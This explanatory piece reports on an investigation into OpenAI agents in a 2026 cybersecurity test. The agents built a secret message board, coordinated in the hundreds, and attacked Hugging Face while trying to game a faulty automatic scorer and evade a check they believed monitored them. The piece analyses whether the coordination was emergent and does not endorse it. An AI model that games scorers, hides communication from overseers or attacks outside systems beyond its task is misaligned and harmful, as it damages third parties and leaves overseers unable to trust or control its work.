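In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of cybersecurity skills, intending each to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board. Roughly 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

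Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible to solve because of an unintended fault in the test. They had a common interest in finding out how to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway, and anything one agent found could help the rest. This search led to the attack on Hugging Face's systems, which the agents carried out to look for clues about the scorer.

The agents organised within days. The agent that started the board passed its work to a newcomer with a larger budget, which became the main coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and the recipients often delegated parts of the work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. The agents also adopted signals such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to keep out of each other's way, though they still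 sometimes came into conflict. These signals were conventions in the strict sense, since other words would have worked just as well.

Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their chance of passing but would tell the others something useful. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes this as the swarm sacrificing its own. The volunteers often gave up less than that description suggests. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, and told at least one that it had no score to lose because it had already spoiled its chances. Such an agent faces no social dilemma, because it loses almost nothing by helping the group.

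This may be another case of copies of one model answering alike. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, says that the main model involved was a single internal OpenAI model, and that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the activity. Shared dispositions probably help explain why over 90% of the agents already active on the board joined the attack, even though they recognised that it was outside their task and unethical. But shared dispositions cannot explain the division of labour, because copies of one model did different jobs depending on the messages they had received. By the stricter definition, this is better evidence of emergent coordination than most of the experiments provide, although nobody ran a comparison group without a board.

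Although the agents were well organised, they had not found a general way past the scorer by 13 July, when the period under investigation ended. They spent much of their effort evading a check on how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI had never built such a check. The mistaken belief that it existed had spread through the group and affected the work of hundreds of agents.

The investigators had six days at OpenAI and more text than they could read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they call unreliable. OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation, which the computer scientist David Duvenaud criticised as "very tightly bracketed" in *'Oh my god!': 1,206 AIs built their own secret chatroom* (Santos Paulo, 2026). The scope excluded the question of whether training had encouraged the coordination, which affects whether it can be called emergent. OpenAI has disclosed that agents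 had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. If agents that did so scored better, training may have reinforced the habit, in which case the agents in July were repeating something their model had already learned.
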